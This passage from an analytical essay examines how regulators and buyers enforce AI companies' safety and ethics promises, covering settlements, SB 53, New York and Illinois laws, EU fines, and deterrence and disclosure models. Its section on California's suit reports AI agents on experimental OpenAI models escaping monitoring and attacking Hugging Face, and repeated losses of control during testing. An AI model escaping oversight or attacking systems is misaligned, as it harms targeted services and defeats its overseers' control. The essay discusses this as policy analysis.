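Texas's attorney general concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate", and in September 2024 Pieces agreed to a settlement under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. Pieces paid nothing, but Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that it accepted stricter rules on its marketing. If Pieces advertises such a figure again, it must explain clearly what the figure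 means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it.

The settlement leaves open whether the rate was false, which is unsatisfying for the hospitals, but it gives future customers the definition and method they would need to challenge a new figure. Texas obtained it under an ordinary consumer law that is not specific to AI.

### What Delphia told investors

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, said between 2019 and 2023 that it fed its clients' personal data into AI models that helped choose investments. It had not built any such system. In March 2024 it agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

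Delphia's claim was AI washing because it exaggerated the technology. But investors also care whether an AI company is safe and law-abiding, so false statements about ethics can break the same rules. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so shareholders could now sue over what it tells the public about its safety practices. To overcome the Hewlett-Packard problem, they would have to point to a definite statement that was false.

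### How far the FTC has changed course

The FTC brought its case against IntelliVision in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Under President Trump it has continued to act against false claims about AI products. In 2025, for example, it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In tests on ordinary writing, the detector was 53 per cent accurate, little better than chance.

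The FTC has retreated from cases that depend on what customers might do with a product. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review past orders that might burden innovation, and the FTC cancelled the Rytr order that December. The IntelliVision order is more secure because it rests on the company's own false advertising.

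In December 2025, as part of his campaign against state AI laws, Trump also ordered the FTC to explain when state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deception. That ban protects people from false claims about bias, but it could therefore also be used to argue against state rules that require companies to reduce bias.

### California makes the promise binding

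The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Those higher-revenue developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its model weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

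The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over a billion dollars' worth of property. It would not apply to our bank's promise to explain refusals. But legislators could use the same design for lenders by requiring each one to publish an explanation policy and punishing it for departing from that policy.

SB 53 separately forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that said it had followed its framework but had not checked would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

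The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An early version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and lawmakers added the exemption for good faith late in the process, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The legislature considered voluntary frameworks inadequate. It said the main developers had already published them, but not all reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours compulsory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

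A company would violate SB 53 if it quietly ignored its promise to pause, but it can still openly change or delete that promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but it needs nobody's consent. The change clause we wrote for our bank was much stricter, requiring 90 days' notice and, for any lower threshold, the ombudsman's agreement.

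### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. Its complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, but the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

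OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and it didn't think this model could. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how a company can benefit from writing its own rules. If the wording is vague enough, the company can choose the reading that suits it, and a good-faith exemption makes it hard to punish the company for that choice.

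*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces. The report describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.) The bargain depends on the government's checks, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

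### New York and Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

The amendments brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for any repeat offence. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the attorney general can sue over false statements, but private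 citizens can't.

New York's main advantage may be its enforcer, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department will have broad power to make rules. It could use that power to set how specific a framework has to be.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the Illinois law requires a yearly independent audit of each large developer's compliance. The audits start in 2028, and the penalties match New York's, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An annual audit should find breaches that an attorney general would otherwise never hear about.

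### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state didn't think the attack met the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. The attack seemed like the kind of event the law was written for, but most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has actually happened. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

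On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

The suit relies on the company's own statements. It alleges that OpenAI misled people by repeatedly assuring the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

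The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, because it concerns the danger itself. Bonta could lose the argument about OpenAI's statements and still win an order requiring the company to make its testing safer. OpenAI could argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are aspirations, or that its customers don't choose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. No court has ruled on any of this.

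In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted letters (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court can order OpenAI to hand over more, whereas the White House's voluntary commitments came with no power to compel answers.

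Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June under its own deceptive practices law. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

### The European code and the fine on X

The EU combines a voluntary code with a binding law. In July 2025 independent experts, working with the European Commission, completed a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

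A developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act. One that refuses to sign must still comply and show it some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the Act or for giving it misleading information, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use it.

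The EU's rules for large online platforms have been in force longer. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking them by selling blue "verified" ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. X is contesting the decision in court.

The blue tick is a clear example of ethics washing, because it once meant that someone had checked an account's identity and later meant mainly that the owner had paid. The other two breaches were of duties that X had never volunteered for, so the Commission didn't need to show that X had made a promise. It would have needed to show one to punish X for releasing its recommendation code late.

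### Paying only for explanations that pass

A public body that buys AI software can make payment conditional on the company keeping its promises. If it doesn't, it may be unable to explain its own decisions. The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from the software company SAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its formula secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to argue that this denied them due process, and the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

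Amsterdam has written standard clauses that require suppliers to help the city explain individual decisions to the people they affect. European model clauses for public buyers build on Amsterdam's. Such clauses are easier to enforce if the buyer also writes into the contract how it will test the explanations.

Suppose a city pays a company 500,000 euros a year for software that assesses housing benefit claims and writes the refusal letters. The city could adapt the tests in the rewritten pledge from our bank example.

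| Payment | When the city pays it |
|---|---|
| 350,000 euros | The software runs as agreed |
| 100,000 euros | An auditor changes the files of 400 refused claimants as their letters advise, and the decision changes in at least 380 |
| 50,000 euros | At least 160 of 200 refused claimants can say what counted most against them and how to correct a mistake |

The city doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or that the promise was material. If the letters fail, the city keeps the money. The company also has to give the auditor access to the software to get paid.

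Claimants aren't parties to the contract, though, and the city may not want them to have good grounds for appeal. It could waive a failed test because it wants to avoid a dispute or can't run its housing office without the software. Publishing the test results would help, as would letting a claimants' organisation demand that the city enforce the contract.

A private company such as our bank could also withhold part of the price of its explanation software until the letters pass. But the bank is more likely to want cheap letters that keep applicants quiet, so contracts probably work best where the buyer has to answer to someone else for the explanations.

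### When breaking a promise pays

If a company cares only about money, it gains by breaking a promise when

G > p × F

G is what the company gains from the breach, p is the chance that someone detects the breach and makes the company pay, and F is the penalty. SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation. The last column below shows the penalty needed to deter a company that could gain $20 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early.

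| Chance of having to pay | Breaking the promise pays if the gain exceeds | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $20 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $40 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $200 million |

Every company that has to publish a framework earns more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so it would earn back the maximum fine in under 18 hours. Even the original maximum of $10 million would have been far too low in this example.

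A single release may involve several violations, such as a skipped test, a false statement about it and a missing report. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them, though the size of the penalty can depend heavily on the count. California's general unfair competition law allows at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading brochure as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted OpenAI's statements in a similar way, the company would owe far more under the unfair competition law than it could under SB 53.

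The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. At 3 per cent, a developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million, so even a 10 per cent chance of the full fine would outweigh a gain of 20 million.

Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than raising the fine. The city in our example tests the letters every year, so a supplier whose letters fail both tests is certain to lose 150,000 euros if the city enforces the contract. A fine of a million euros with a 15 per cent chance of being paid has the same expected cost. The yearly audits in Illinois should also make detection more likely, provided the companies can't choose lenient auditors.

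The formula leaves out lost customers, legal bills and engineers who resign out of embarrassment. These can matter more than the fine, although a company with loyal customers may hardly notice them. The formula also assumes that someone weighed the costs and decided to break the promise. Crilly and colleagues found that gaps between promise and practice often open without any such decision. A larger fine won't do much about a breach that managers don't know about, but an audit might help.

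### Why punishment can produce silence

A company can avoid all these penalties by claiming less. If IntelliVision had said nothing about bias, the FTC would have had no case on that point. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell analysed this problem in a 2011 model of greenwashing, in which a firm knows more than the public about its environmental record and may publish good results while hiding bad ones. An activist group may audit the firm and punish it for doing so. Lyon and Maxwell found that more pressure from activists reduces greenwashing but leads some firms to disclose less.

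A simplified version with our bank shows why. The bank has tested its explanations for two products, mortgages and car loans. The mortgage letters passed and the car loan letters failed. A product brings in 10 million euros of extra business if the public is certain it passed, and 4 million if the public thinks there is a 40 per cent chance it passed.

People think an unpublished result has a 40 per cent chance of being good if the bank is little trusted and a 70 per cent chance if it is well trusted. If the well-trusted bank publishes only its mortgage result, it gains 10 million euros from mortgages and 7 million from car loans. The expected penalty is 8 million euros. The table shows each bank's gain in millions of euros.

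| Rule | Bank | Publishes both | Publishes only the good result | Publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Little trusted | 10 | **14** | 8 |
| No penalty | Well trusted | 10 | **17** | 14 |
| Penalty for publishing only the good result | Little trusted | **10** | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for publishing only the good result | Well trusted | 10 | 9 | **14** |
| Duty to publish both | Little trusted | **10** | 6 | 0 |
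| Duty to publish both | Well trusted | **10** | 9 | 6 |

Without a penalty, both banks advertise the good result and hide the bad one. The penalty makes the little-trusted bank publish both, because it needs the good result to win people over. The well-trusted bank does better by saying nothing and living off its reputation. A larger penalty for half-truths would not change its mind, since silence costs it nothing. (The example keeps the public's beliefs fixed, whereas in Lyon and Maxwell's model people also draw conclusions from a firm's silence.)

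There is some evidence of such silence in climate policy. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 companies by South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, nearly a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them beyond the minimum. The survey doesn't show that they feared punishment. In AI, Wan and colleagues suspected that fear of liability keeps some developers quiet.

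Applicants are better off if our bank removes "fair and explainable AI" from its website because it has no evidence for the phrase. They lose only if the bank also stops publishing accurate information, such as its own test results. The law on deception gives the bank no reason to keep publishing that information.

### What compulsory disclosure costs

A duty to publish both results removes the advantage of staying silent, as the last two rows of the table show. This is the best argument for laws like SB 53. A developer can't escape SB 53 by taking its safety framework off its website, because having no framework is also a violation. The duty also needs a serious penalty. If the expected penalty in our example were 3 million instead of 8 million, both banks would break the law and publish only the good result.

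However, a law can require a company to publish commitments without requiring strong ones. A developer that must comply with its own framework has a reason to write a weaker one, and SB 53 allows this. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying what companies must report. For example, a law might require every lender to have an outside auditor test 400 refusal letters a year and to publish how many failed. The lender could not then choose a flattering measure or publish a list of values instead.

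Lenders will work on whatever a fixed test measures and may neglect the rest, so the regulator would have to revise the test from time to time. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that a regulator could easily end up with hundreds of complete reports that help nobody.

Compulsory reports also cost money to write, which is harder on small companies. SB 53 exempts most of them, though the legislature admits that a smaller developer could one day pose a catastrophic risk too. Publication may also help thieves or rivals, so SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

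In the United States, free speech law also limits what states can make companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force X to report how it defines hate speech and disinformation, because this would make the company express opinions on contested subjects. Courts give states more room to require plain facts, so a law that makes a lender report how many of its letters failed a test is more likely to survive than one that makes it explain how it defines fairness.
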